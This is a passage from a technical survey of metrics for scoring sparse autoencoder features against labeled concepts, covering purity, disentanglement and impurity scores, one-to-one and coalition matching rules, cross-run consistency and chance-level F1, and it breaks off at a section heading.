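Each image can have several labels, so a photograph of a man with a dog counts toward both "person" and "dog", and very common labels have an advantage. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also warn that the labels are incomplete. They use purity mainly to compare two methods on the same labels, and don't take a high score as proof of a perfect concept feature or a low score as proof of a bad one.

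*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* applies the same idea to image patches with Purity@k, using k = 16. Each patch has exactly one label, so the score equals clustering purity for a cluster of 16 patches. The definition doesn't require the patches to come from different images, so all 16 could show the same large pool table in one image.

The paper pairs purity with coverage, the share of classes for which at least one feature has an average precision of 0.3 or more. Coverage is calculated over the concepts, so a missing concept lowers it. The two scores can move in opposite directions. When the researchers changed a Matryoshka autoencoder to keep only the k strongest features per patch, purity fell from 0.81 to 0.79, but the number of covered classes rose from 61 to 87 out of 151. On fish photographs with ten labeled body parts, purity was only 0.50,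 but coverage was 0.7.

A concept can be split among several features and still count as covered. Feature A alone has an average precision of 0.64 for "dog", which is enough. If the dogs were divided equally among four features, each would have an average precision of 0.325 and the concept would still count as covered, but with five features it would not.

### Purity over every activation

Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, count every image on which a feature fires. They call the class with the most such images the feature's dominant class, and compute two scores:

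binary purity = firing images in the dominant class / all firing images

weighted purity = total activation on the dominant class / total activation

Binary purity is the same as precision with a threshold of zero, and as the purity of one cluster. For D it is 0.67. If D's value is 3 on dogs and 1 on cats, its weighted purity is 300/350 = 0.86. If the values are reversed, it falls to 0.40, because "dog" is still the dominant class even though most of the activation is now on cats.

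Binary purity has a ceiling that depends on how often features fire. Jacquier and colleagues measured purity on ImageNet, where each of 1,000 classes covers 0.1% of the images. Their autoencoders have 8,192 features, so with 32 active per image, the average feature fires on 0.39% of images. Even if it fired on every image of one class, its purity could not exceed 0.256.

| Active features per image | Ceiling at the average firing rate | Standard autoencoder | With a new training penalty |
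|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.256 | 0.244 | 0.384 |
| 64 | 0.128 | 0.127 | 0.174 |
| 128 | 0.064 | 0.065 | 0.079 |

The last two columns show measured averages for one of the three image models in the study. They can exceed the ceiling because features that fire less often than average have higher ceilings. Still, the drop in these averages from 32 to 128 active features is about what the arithmetic alone would produce. The researchers compare methods only at the same number of active features, which removes most of this effect. A penalty could still raise average purity by making firing rates less even, without making any feature more faithful to a class. The same penalty also raised weighted purity, from 0.417 to 0.553 with 32 active features.

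The ceiling is also a problem for broad features. A feature that fires on every image of ten dog breeds, each a separate class, has a purity of 0.1 no matter how well it detects those dogs.

### Splitting raises average purity

Clustering purity weights clusters by size, so splitting a pure cluster doesn't change the score. The versions above give every feature equal weight. Suppose an autoencoder has two features, C with purity 0.5 and another with purity 1 that fires on all 100 dogs. Their average purity is 0.75. Replacing the dog feature with A and B raises the average to 0.83, and replacing it with ten pure fragments raises it to 0.95. Deleting C raises it to 1, even though no remaining feature detects cats.

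A researcher who selects autoencoders by average purity will therefore tend to favor fragmentation. Recall, which falls with each split, would reveal the problem.

### Scores from disentanglement research

Disentanglement researchers study models that are supposed to store each independent property of the data, such as an object's shape or position, in a separate number. To score a model, they start with a table of how much information each number contains about each property.

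The mutual information gap takes the two most informative features for each concept:

gap = [I(best feature; concept) − I(second-best feature; concept)] / H(concept)

It then averages over concepts. If each feature either fires or doesn't, I(feature; concept)/H(concept) is the homogeneity of a clustering with two clusters, the inputs on which the feature fires and all the others. The gap is then the difference between two homogeneity scores. For "dog", A has a homogeneity of 0.49 and B has 0.31, so with features A, B and C the gap is 0.18. Replacing A and B with a single perfect dog feature would raise it to 0.97. If A and B each fired on 50 dogs, the gap would be 0, the same as if no feature carried information about dogs.

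A second approach produces three scores. It trains a model to predict every concept from all the features and records how much each prediction relies on each feature.

- **Disentanglement** is high when a feature matters for only one concept. It is 1 minus the entropy of the feature's importance across concepts.
- **Completeness** is high when a concept depends on only one feature. It is 1 minus the entropy of the concept's importance across features.
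- **Informativeness** is the accuracy of the predictions.

The entropies use logarithms whose base is the number of concepts or features, so they range from 0 to 1. These scores describe a split much better than a gap does. If the model relies equally on A and B to predict "dog" and on nothing else, informativeness is perfect, both features have a disentanglement of 1, and only completeness falls. How far it falls depends on the size of the dictionary. For this split, completeness is 0.5 with four features and 0.93 with 16,384.

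In *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) argue that disentanglement scores don't suit concepts. Many of these scores assume that a model represents each concept with a single number, which some newer models don't do. Some scores also need access to the process that generated the data. The scores also treat dependence between features as a fault, even though real concepts are often correlated, as many bird attributes are.

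The researchers tested the scores on two artificial representations of five concepts. In the pure one, each concept's number was a random value between 0.95 and 1 when the concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 when it was absent. In the impure one, they divided both ranges into 16 slots and used the slot to encode the other four concepts, so all five could be read from any one number. The mutual information gap was 99.93% for both representations. Disentanglement was 99.99% for the pure representation and 99.50% for the impure one, a statistically significant but tiny drop.

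The researchers suspect that the problem lies in the estimate of mutual information, which is sensitive to its settings. With exact mutual information, the gap would be 0 for the impure representation, so the formula itself is not at fault. Each slot is only about 0.003 wide, so a histogram with bins of 0.05 would put all 16 slots in the same bin. The test is also demanding, because a simple linear predictor could hardly use differences that small. Whether they count as an impurity therefore depends on what uses the representation.

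### Predicting every concept from every feature

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a replacement, the oracle impurity score, which allows for correlated concepts:

1. For every pair of concepts i and j, train a small neural network to predict the label of j from the representation of i. Record its AUROC on new data in row i, column j of a "purity matrix".
2. Make a second matrix in the same way, but predict from the true label of i. This captures how much the concepts reveal about each other in the data.
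3. Subtract one matrix from the other, square the entries, add them up and take the square root. Multiply by 2 and divide by the number of concepts.

A score of 0 means that each representation predicts every concept exactly as well as its label does. The impure representation scored 22.6% and the pure one 4.7%. The score depends on the networks used for prediction, but in the researchers' tests it was stable once the networks had at least 32 hidden units.

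They also checked whether the impurity score predicts a practical failure. A concept bottleneck model predicts labeled concepts and then produces its answer from those predictions alone, so a person can change the answer by correcting a concept. The researchers compared two such models with similar accuracy, one that passed on probabilities and one that passed on unbounded values. Setting randomly chosen concepts to their true values improved the first model's answers but made the second model's worse, and the second model had the higher impurity score.

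The method is poorly suited to scoring sparse autoencoders because it is designed for one representation per concept. When there are more features than concepts, the researchers pair them greedily, starting with the highest AUROC. With features A, B and C, this pairs A with dog and C with cat, and drops B. The impurity is then 0.20, compared with 0.04 for a single dog feature and C. Almost all of the increase comes from the 40 dogs that A misses, so a perfectly precise feature counts as impure because its recall is low. Adding D raises the score to 0.40, because D replaces A as the partner for dog, having a higher AUROC, but also predicts cats. This impurity is real, but the score alone doesn't distinguish it from the effect of low recall.

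A companion measure, the niche impurity score, tests for information spread over several features. It removes all features whose correlation with a concept exceeds a cutoff, predicts the concept from the rest, and averages the AUROC over concepts and cutoffs. This can detect a split because, at cutoffs between 0.61 and 0.76, it removes A but leaves B, which still helps to predict "dog".

### Purity as the gap between two matches

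Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, use "purity" for a gap score based on variation of information (VI), the distance between two partitions. They compare every labeled concept with every concept prediction of a bottleneck model:

agreement = 1 / (1 + VI)

purity = average over concepts of (best agreement − second-best agreement)

This measures whether one predictor stands out for each concept. As with the mutual information gap, two equally good predictors give a score of 0. The table shows several scores for the example, with C present in every column.

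| Score | One dog feature | Split 60–40 (A and B) | Split 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average binary purity | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Coverage at 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oracle impurity (lower is better) | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Mutual information gap for dog | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0 |
| CBM-Bench purity for dog | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0 |

The same split, in which two precise features share the concept, raises one kind of purity and reduces another to zero, and neither result describes this sharing.

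The perfect dog feature has a CBM-Bench purity of only 0.48, because C, which never fires on a dog, still has an agreement of 0.52. With yes-or-no predictions and entropy in bits, purity can never exceed 2/3. It can be much lower for rare concepts, because two rarely firing variables have little entropy, so the distance between them is small even when they are unrelated. For a concept present in one input in 1,000, a perfect predictor has a purity of about 0.02 if the runner-up is unrelated and fires equally rarely. Measuring entropy with natural logarithms also changes the values.

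This makes purity hard to compare across datasets. Alshami and colleagues found lower purity on two datasets of object parts than on bird attributes, and concluded that the part labels are harder to recover exclusively. Differences in prevalence could explain some of the gap. They also add 1 − purity to two other terms to estimate the risk of correcting a model's concepts by hand. They weight the terms equally because each lies between 0 and 1, but purity covers only part of that range. They do call the sum a heuristic and report its components separately.

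Their main finding about purity is that "hard" bottleneck models, which pass on yes-or-no concepts, score higher than "soft" ones, which pass on probabilities or vectors. Some of this difference may come from the formula. Suppose a soft model gives half the dogs a value of 0.9, the other half 0.6, and everything else 0. A threshold of 0.5 separates the dogs from everything else perfectly, but if the calculation treats 0.9 and 0.6 as different groups, VI is 0.1 bits and agreement falls from 1 to 0.91.

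### Clustering the representation itself

Other scores run a clustering algorithm on the model's representation. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced bottleneck models that represent each concept with a vector. Since a vector has no single threshold at which it fires, they needed another way to check whether it matches its label. Their Concept Alignment Score borrows homogeneity directly:

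1. Take the vectors that represent one concept, one for each test input.
2. Group them into a chosen number of clusters with k-medoids, an algorithm that builds each cluster around one of the inputs.
3. Compute the homogeneity of these clusters, using only the yes-or-no label of that concept.
4. Repeat for every concept and average.
5. Repeat with 2 clusters, 52, 102 and so on, up to the number of inputs, and average again.

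The score uses homogeneity legitimately even when an input has many concepts, because the cluster label and the concept label each form a partition. Concept embedding models scored as well as or better than ordinary bottleneck models. Models that added unsupervised units to the bottleneck scored up to 25% lower.

Averaging homogeneity over cluster counts avoids choosing one count arbitrarily, but it inflates the score. Homogeneity is always 1 when every input has its own cluster, and about half of the cluster counts leave fewer than two inputs per cluster on average. If a concept is present in half of the inputs, clusters of nearly equal size that are unrelated to it would still have an average homogeneity of about 0.5. This baseline is higher for rarer concepts, so a score of 0.6 may be close to chance.

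Homogeneity also does not measure structure within a label. In the bird dataset, the vectors for "has white wings" formed separate groups for birds with and without white wings, and smaller groups by species within each. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues consider this a strength, since the vectors capture more than the label. But the dataset assigns attributes by species, so a vector that reveals the species also reveals the bird's other attributes. The oracle impurity score would count much of this extra information as impurity, while the Concept Alignment Score does not penalize it.

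Alshami and colleagues use clustering without labels to detect features with several meanings. For each feature, they take the 15 images that activate it most, represent the relevant regions with a separate image model, and divide the regions into two to six clusters. A silhouette score measures how much closer each region is to its own cluster than to the nearest other one. If the best score exceeds a threshold, they classify the feature as having several visual meanings. The results correlated with human judgments. The test would flag D if its top images included both dogs and cats, but not if its 15 strongest activations were all on dogs. It can't detect splitting, because it doesn't compare features with each other.

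### When a clustering score suits features

"Most common class" has a clear meaning when labels are mutually exclusive, as when each ImageNet image has one class or each patch in a labeled scene has one object. When labels overlap, a feature for leashes may appear to be a feature for dogs, people or parks, depending on which label is most common in the dataset.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues faced this restriction when they estimated the information shared by a whole representation and its labels. Their method required mutually exclusive labels, so it worked for the final classes but not for concepts, several of which can be true of one input. For concepts, they instead computed the conditional entropy one concept at a time and averaged the results. The same approach works for other clustering scores, but it ignores how concepts combine.

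Clustering scores also suit groups of features that a researcher wants to treat as a unit. Alone, A has a homogeneity of 0.49 for "dog", because the inputs on which it does not fire include 40 dogs. Treating A and B as a two-number representation and forming three clusters raises homogeneity to 1. The split between the features no longer lowers the score, which is right for someone asking whether the representation contains the concept but wrong for someone who wants a single dog feature.

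For one feature and one overlapping concept, clustering scores give no information beyond the table of four counts. Feature A would have the same purity as a feature that fires on a single dog.

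## Matching features to concepts: one to one or several to one

To score a whole dictionary against a list of concepts, a researcher has to decide which feature supplies each concept's score. The usual starting point is a table with a similarity, such as F1, for every feature-concept pair. A pairing rule then picks entries from the table. The choice of rule matters most when two concepts compete for one feature. This happens in the running example if we remove C, so that D is the only feature that fires on cats:

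| F1 | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dog** | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| **Cat** | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

### Three pairing rules

**Best match** assigns each concept its highest-scoring feature, even if another concept has the same one. D scores highest in both rows, so the mean F1 over the two concepts is (0.80 + 0.50)/2 = 0.65.

**Greedy one-to-one assignment** matches the feature and concept with the highest score in the table, removes both, and repeats until no features or no concepts remain. It first matches D to dog. That leaves only A and B for cat, and neither fires on cats, so the mean score is (0.80 + 0)/2 = 0.40.

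**Hungarian matching** finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total score. It pairs A with dog and D with cat, for a mean of (0.75 + 0.50)/2 = 0.625. One version of the algorithm adds concepts one at a time and reassigns earlier ones when that raises the total. It first matches dog to D. It can then match cat to A, which adds 0, or match cat to D and move dog to A, which adds 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. It chooses the second option.

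The best-match mean is never lower than the Hungarian mean, which is never lower than the greedy mean. If every concept has a different highest-scoring feature, all three rules choose the same pairs. When we put C back, for example, all three match D to dog and C to cat, for a mean of 0.73. The greedy total is at least half the maximum, because each pair the greedy rule takes blocks at most two pairs of the best assignment, and neither of those can have a higher score.

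*Convergent Learning*, a 2015 comparison of separately trained image networks, matches units in one network to units in another in two ways, with and without allowing several units to share a partner. Both methods gave most units the same partner, especially the highly correlated ones. One proposed explanation for the exceptions is that networks use different numbers of units for the same material, such as six filters for human faces in one network and five in the other.

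The rules also differ in how much computation they need. Best match needs one pass over the table, and greedy assignment needs to sort it. Hungarian matching takes time proportional to n³ for two lists of length n. For lists of different lengths, the time is roughly proportional to the longer length times the square of the shorter one. With 312 bird attributes and 4,096 features, that is about 400 million steps, which is trivial. Matching two large dictionaries takes longer. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to match 65,536 features with 65,536 others.

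When the numbers of features and concepts differ, one-to-one matching leaves some of the longer list unmatched. Unmatched features don't lower a score that is averaged over concepts. If concepts are left unmatched, the evaluator has to decide whether to count them as zeros. For example, if D were the only feature, its match with dog would score 0.80. The mean would be 0.80 over matched pairs, but 0.40 over both concepts with the unmatched one counted as zero.

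A one-to-one rule also makes each concept's score depend on which other concepts are in the list. If we delete "cat" from the labels, Hungarian matching assigns feature D to "dog" instead of feature A. The rule can also take a perfect feature away from its concept. Suppose 48 of the 100 dogs are also labeled "puppy". Feature X fires on all 100 dogs and nothing else, and feature Y fires on 48 dogs, 10 of which are puppies.

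| Pairs | Total F1 | Total IoU |
|---|---|---|
| X–dog and Y–puppy | 1.00 + 0.21 = 1.21 | 1.00 + 0.12 = 1.12 |
| X–puppy and Y–dog | 0.65 + 0.65 = 1.30 | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |

Hungarian matching gives the perfect dog feature to "puppy" when the scores are F1, but not when they are IoU. Best match and greedy assignment depend only on the order of the scores, which is the same for F1 and IoU, so they choose the same partners with either metric. Hungarian matching adds the scores up, so it also depends on their sizes.

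The name of a matching rule can be misleading. Klotz and colleagues call their per-concept best match "one-to-one" because each attribute gets one feature, but several attributes can select the same feature.

### Averaging over concepts or over features

Best match can also run in the other direction, with each feature looking for its best concept. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) describes the rule as asymmetric by design, since the result depends on which side does the choosing. (It also chooses partners on one set of inputs and computes the score on another, a sensible precaution with any of these rules.)

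With all four features in the example, the average over concepts is 0.73 and the average over features is 0.70. Deleting C, the better of the two cat features, lowers the average over concepts to 0.65. It also raises the average over features to 0.71, because C's F1 of 0.67 is below the average of the other three.

An average over concepts estimates how well the dictionary will serve a researcher who needs a given concept. An average over features estimates the chance that a feature picked from the dictionary has a known meaning. This second average makes little sense when the labels cover only a small part of what the model represents. With 32,000 features and only 312 labeled bird attributes, for example, most features would score badly however clear their meaning. Studies that count matches above a cutoff also differ in whether they count features or concepts. Simon and Zou counted protein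 features with an F1 above 0.5, while the later work on protein structure prediction counted concepts, and neither figure can be converted into the other.

Averaging over features is more defensible on synthetic data, where every true direction is known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average precision, recall and F1 this way. But their autoencoders have 4,096 features and the data has 16,384 directions, so at least 12,288 directions are not matched to any feature, and failing to learn them does not lower the average.

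### The mean correlation coefficient and feature uniqueness

The standard one-to-one score on synthetic data is the mean correlation coefficient. Many papers abbreviate it to MCC, which also stands for the Matthews correlation. To compute it, one takes the absolute cosine similarity between every learned direction and every true direction, runs Hungarian matching, and averages over the matched pairs:

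mean correlation coefficient = (1/n) × Σ |cos(learned direction, true direction)|

where n is the length of the shorter list. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces the score to work from 2016 on recovering hidden source signals. In that field, researchers usually correlate the values of the true and estimated signals across inputs instead of comparing directions.

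Because n is the shorter length, anything left unmatched does not affect the score. An autoencoder with 4,096 features could have a perfect score after learning only a quarter of the 16,384 directions. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Guards the Guardians?* with artificial representations that copied some of ten independent factors exactly and dropped the rest. The mean correlation coefficient was 1.0 however many factors were dropped, even when only one remained. By contrast, when a regression predicted all ten factors from the representation, the share of variance it explained was close to the share of factors kept.

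They also found that correlated factors inflate the version computed from values. If every unit mixes all the factors, the score should be well below 1. But it approaches 1 as the factors become more correlated, because a mixture of nearly identical signals resembles each of them. Concepts that usually occur together could raise a score in the same way.

Feature uniqueness, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report alongside the mean correlation coefficient, detects crowding. Each feature picks the true direction it most resembles, with reuse allowed:

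uniqueness = number of different directions picked / number of features

A value of 1 means that no two features track the same direction. In the running example, the same count using F1 gives 0.5, because A, B and D all match dog best and only C matches cat best. Uniqueness ignores how close each match is, so a dictionary of features that match poorly can still score 1 if their matches are all different.

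### Matching one dictionary to another

If an autoencoder's features change whenever someone retrains it, a good match with a concept may be specific to one training run. Several studies have therefore matched dictionaries to each other.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each on a layer of the language model Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed for the initial weights. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose ran Hungarian matching once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

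By this definition, 42% of features were shared. In a larger pair of autoencoders, with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Among nine autoencoders trained on the smaller model with different seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were still interpretable.

Hungarian matching must pair even features that have no good match. It paired a feature for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations with one for characters inside longer, often non-English words, at a similarity of 0.10. Without a similarity cutoff, a list of matched pairs contains many like this.

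Replacing Hungarian matching with each feature's nearest neighbor left the share of common features essentially unchanged, and most features had the same similarity under both rules. This suggests that the choice of rule matters little for dictionaries of equal size, where two features rarely share the same close counterpart. It is weaker evidence for concept lists, where overlapping labels such as "dog" and "golden retriever" often match the same feature best.

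Song and colleagues propose routinely reporting the mean correlation coefficient between runs as a measure of consistency. It was about 0.80 for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of active features, trained on another layer of Pythia 160M. This result is compatible with the 42% figure because 0.80 is an average cosine similarity of decoder vectors, while 42% is the share of features that pass a strict test on both encoder and decoder vectors. The dictionaries also differ, and Song and colleagues selected the training settings with the highest consistency.

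Their average also covers a wide range, from a mean similarity of 0.51 between the rarest features and their partners to 0.96 for the most frequent features. A language model rated how similar the partners' text explanations were on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.12 averaged 1.7. So the cosine is informative about meaning, at least as automated explanations describe it.

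In a synthetic test with 160 features and only 80 true directions, the features' similarity to the true directions was 0.95, but their similarity between runs was 0.77. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to surplus features, since several features can match one direction well and each run ends up with different ones. Some of the gap also comes from the formula, because the comparison with the true directions uses the best 80 pairs and drops the other 80 features, while the comparison between runs pairs all 160.

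Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, an October study, varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. They matched autoencoders trained on small samples to a reference trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's test. These are the results for one design on the language model Gemma 2 2B:

| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder matching choose the same partner | Same partner and both similarities above 0.7 |
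|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

With 5 million tokens, the partner is the same in both matchings for two thirds of the features, but hardly any of these features closely resemble their partners. Agreement only means that the partner was the best one available. In one example of medium similarity, from a different design, a feature for medical words was matched with a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

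Agreement on partners may also come from shared initial weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, both features have the same index number, which would be very unlikely unless the two runs started from the same weights. In that case, a feature can resemble its counterpart without having learned the same thing. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about a study that matched features across layers of the Gemma 2 models, because all the autoencoders in the collection it used started from one seed.

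All these studies compare vectors, which is only one way to define sameness. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, a November paper, distinguish three:

- Decoder similarity is the cosine between the directions that two features add to the reconstruction.
- Activation similarity is the cosine between their values across inputs.
- Causal similarity compares how the model's output changes when one removes each feature's contribution.

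Decoder similarity and activation similarity can provably disagree completely, even if both autoencoders reconstruct the model's activations perfectly. For example, if features A and B add the same "dog" direction but never fire on the same input, their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. A researcher would call them duplicates when matching by direction but unrelated when matching by firing. Scores against labels, such as F1, also depend on when features fire.

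### Why splitting and absorption defeat one-to-one matching

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes splitting as a union of narrow, nearly disjoint features. A one-to-one rule can use only one of these features. If a concept splits equally into k features with perfect precision, each has a recall of 1/k and an F1 of 2/(k + 1). The F1 is 0.67 for two features, 0.33 for five and 0.18 for ten, although the features together identify the concept perfectly.

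The remaining pieces can then match other concepts, which may or may not be appropriate. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into commas, periods and question marks, with no general feature left. A one-to-one rule would score this dictionary well on the labels "comma" and "period" but poorly on "punctuation", so the dictionary would look bad if "punctuation" were the only label.

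Joshi and colleagues found that the mean correlation coefficient fell when they spread each factor over more units, for example its sine and its cosine. The coefficient was about 0.85 with two units per factor and 0.65 with ten, though the factors remained fully recoverable from the units.

Absorption causes a different conflict. In the earlier example, the dog feature misses 40 golden retrievers because of a retriever feature. If "golden retriever" is also a label, the retriever feature matches it perfectly, while the dog feature scores 0.75 for "dog". Repairing the dog score would require counting the retriever feature toward both concepts, which a one-to-one rule forbids. Specialized measures of absorption exist, but according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the published rates depend on three hand-set thresholds and come without an estimate of false positives.

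One remedy is to match features fractionally. Suvorikova and colleagues give each feature a mass equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared activation. An optimal transport plan then moves all the mass of one dictionary onto the other, minimizing the total dissimilarity between matched features, weighted by the mass moved. A feature can split its mass among several partners, but no partner can receive more than its own mass.

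If one dictionary has a single dog feature of constant strength and the other has A and B, the plan sends 60% of the dog feature's mass to A and 40% to B. In the absorption example, 60% of the general feature's mass goes to the version with the gap and 40% to the feature that absorbed the retrievers. These splits hold only when the features involved are considered in isolation, because in a full dictionary the plan can also send some of that mass to any other feature.

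The fractions can differ widely between the two features in a pair. Two autoencoders trained on a small model of children's stories each had a feature for words such as "mom" and "dad". One feature sent 98.75% of its mass to the other, but that mass made up only 54.76% of the other's total, so the first is roughly contained in the second. A one-to-one match would list them as a pair and lose this information. Suvorikova and colleagues warn that such fractions don't prove that two features mean the same thing or have the same effect on the model.

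### Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit

For labels, Klotz and colleagues propose to match each concept with a small group of features, which they call a coalition. Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit builds it greedily:

1. Start with an empty coalition. The residual, meaning the set of inputs still to be explained, contains every input with the concept.
2. Compute F-beta between each feature and the residual, and take the feature with the highest score.
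3. Combine it with the coalition by logical OR, so that the coalition fires whenever any of its members does.
4. Compute the F1 of the enlarged coalition for the original concept. If it is no higher than before, discard the new feature and stop.
5. Otherwise keep the feature, remove the inputs on which it fires from the residual, and return to step 2, up to a maximum number of features.

The concept's score is the coalition's final F1. The weight β affects only the choice in step 2, and Klotz and colleagues recommend values of at most 1, which favor precision. Later members can raise recall, but they can't remove false positives because the coalition combines its members with OR.

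Here is the procedure for "dog" with all four features. C never fires on dogs, so it scores 0 throughout.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores against all 100 dogs | A 0.75, B 0.57, D 0.80 | A 0.88, B 0.77, D 0.71 |
| First feature | D | A |
| Dogs left in the residual | 0 | 40 |
| Scores against the residual | all 0 | A 0, B 1.00, D 0.31 |
| Second feature | none improves F1 | B |
| Final F1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

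With β = 1, the procedure picks D, has nothing left to explain and stops with the 50 cats still included. With β = 0.5, it picks A and B. Any β below about 0.87, the value at which A and D tie, gives the same result.

Lowering β only partly solves the problem. If the dogs were spread over four equal features instead of two, each would have an F-beta of 0.63 at β = 0.5, and D would again score higher, at 0.71. At β = 0.25 each of the four features would outscore D, but with the recommended limit of three features, the coalition would cover only 75 dogs and reach an F1 of 0.86. Klotz and colleagues found the same trade-off on bird attributes. With β = 1 the score rose quickly and then stopped improving, while lower values needed larger coalitions but reached higher final scores. They chose 0.5 as a compromise, and a limit of three features because scores leveled off beyond it.

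Updating the residual matters as much as the choice of β. The k features with the highest individual F1 tend to be redundant, like D and A. Selecting them is simpler, but on everyday scenes, with ten features per concept, it gave one autoencoder a mean score of 0.08 after subtracting an untrained baseline, compared with 0.34 for Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit.

Whatever the value of β, combining features with OR can't express a concept that requires two features to fire together. For "cat", the procedure picks C and stops at an F1 of 0.67, but a rule requiring both C and D would be perfect, because both fire on all 50 cats and never fire together on anything else. Klotz and colleagues use "striped belly" to motivate coalitions, but an OR of a stripe feature and a belly feature also fires on striped wings and plain bellies. The procedure therefore repairs splitting into alternatives, such as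 breeds or letter cases, and can repair absorption, but it can't combine a color with a body part.

### Sparse probes with several features

A k-sparse probe, usually a logistic regression on k features, can also use several features per concept. With k = 1, it amounts to best match with a fitted threshold. With larger k, it can combine features in many ways besides an OR.

For example, neither feature C nor feature D is a clean feature for cats or dogs, but a probe that uses both features would score 1 on each concept. The dog probe has weight 1 on D, weight −1 on C and a threshold of 0.5, and it works because C cancels D on every cat. The cat probe has weight 1 on both features and a threshold of 1.5.

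| | Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit | k-sparse probe |
|---|---|---|
| Uses activation strength | no | yes |
| Fits weights and a threshold | no | yes |
| Can require two features together | no | yes |
| Can subtract one feature from another | no | yes |
| Result reads as | "any of these features fires" | a weighted sum |

The probe is better for building a detector or testing whether a few features contain the information. It is less suited to checking whether features mean what their labels suggest, because a threshold or a negative weight can hide false positives. Klotz and colleagues also tried a matching method that keeps activation strength, but found that Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit chose features that responded better to edits of the concept in an image.

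Good probing results also don't show that a dictionary has stable features. Ghosh and colleagues found that probes with k = 1 were about as accurate on autoencoders trained with 5 million tokens as on the 500-million-token reference, even though only 2.2% of the features in one design had a close counterpart in the reference.

### Can a coalition invent a concept?

One objection to allowing several features per concept is that a large dictionary contains many narrow features, and some union of them may fit a label that the model never represents as a unit. In the extreme case of one feature per input, a union of unlimited size could match any label perfectly, including a random one. More realistically, ten features for individual dog breeds could together match the label "dog" in a model that represents the breeds as unrelated.

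One of Klotz and colleagues' safeguards against this is a stopping rule that keeps coalitions small. When they allowed up to 20 features, half of the 312 bird attributes used five or fewer, and very few used more than ten. They regard coalitions that large as a sign that the autoencoder has not properly learned the attribute. They also subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder, whose coalitions can fit labels only by luck.

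Their main safeguard is an experiment. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one labeled property, such as a bird with a solid or a spotted breast, or a street with and without a car. After filtering, they had 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. For each pair, they checked whether the coalition for the added property switched on and the coalition for the removed one switched off:

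score = average change in the added property's coalition − average change in the removed property's coalition

Each change is 1, 0 or −1, so a perfect score is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, where objects were only removed. Untrained autoencoders and random activations scored close to zero. The test can expose coalitions that rely on context. For example, the four pictures that most strongly activated one feature matched to "sports ball" were all of tennis, and one contained no visible ball.

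Statistical matching only sometimes predicted the results of this test. Across autoencoders, the two scores were positively correlated for birds. For everyday scenes, the correlation was near zero for coalitions and negative for single features. Coalitions also responded to some edits that left their property unchanged, switching on or off in 21% of such cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low.

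The experiment rules out many accidental matches but doesn't fully answer the objection. A coalition of ten breed features would pass, because removing a dog from a picture switches off whichever breed feature was active. Passing the test shows that the coalition responds to dogs, but determining whether the model groups the breeds together would require evidence about how later layers use those features.

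## Correcting for chance, dictionary size and noise

In the running example, a feature that fires on every input has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.18 for "dog", although it carries no information about dogs. Matching makes this worse, because the best of many uninformative features scores higher than a typical one. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the concept's prevalence, the number of features searched and the number of inputs.

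### Chance levels for F1

Suppose a feature fires on a share q of inputs, regardless of whether they carry a concept with prevalence p. Its precision is about p and its recall is about q, so

F1 ≈ 2pq / (p + q)

The F1 expected from a feature that fires independently of the concept rises with its firing rate q. It reaches 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of inputs containing the concept, when the feature always fires. That maximum is 0.02 for a concept present in 1% of inputs, 0.18 at 10% and 0.67 at 50%, so on a balanced test set a feature with no information about the concept can score 0.67. Fitting the cutoff makes this level easy to reach, since any neuron or probe will fire on every input if its threshold is low enough.

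In the bird dataset that Klotz and colleagues use, the average image has about 32 of the 312 attributes, so the average prevalence is about 10%. A feature that always fires would have a mean F1 of at most 0.19 over all attributes.

### The best of many random features

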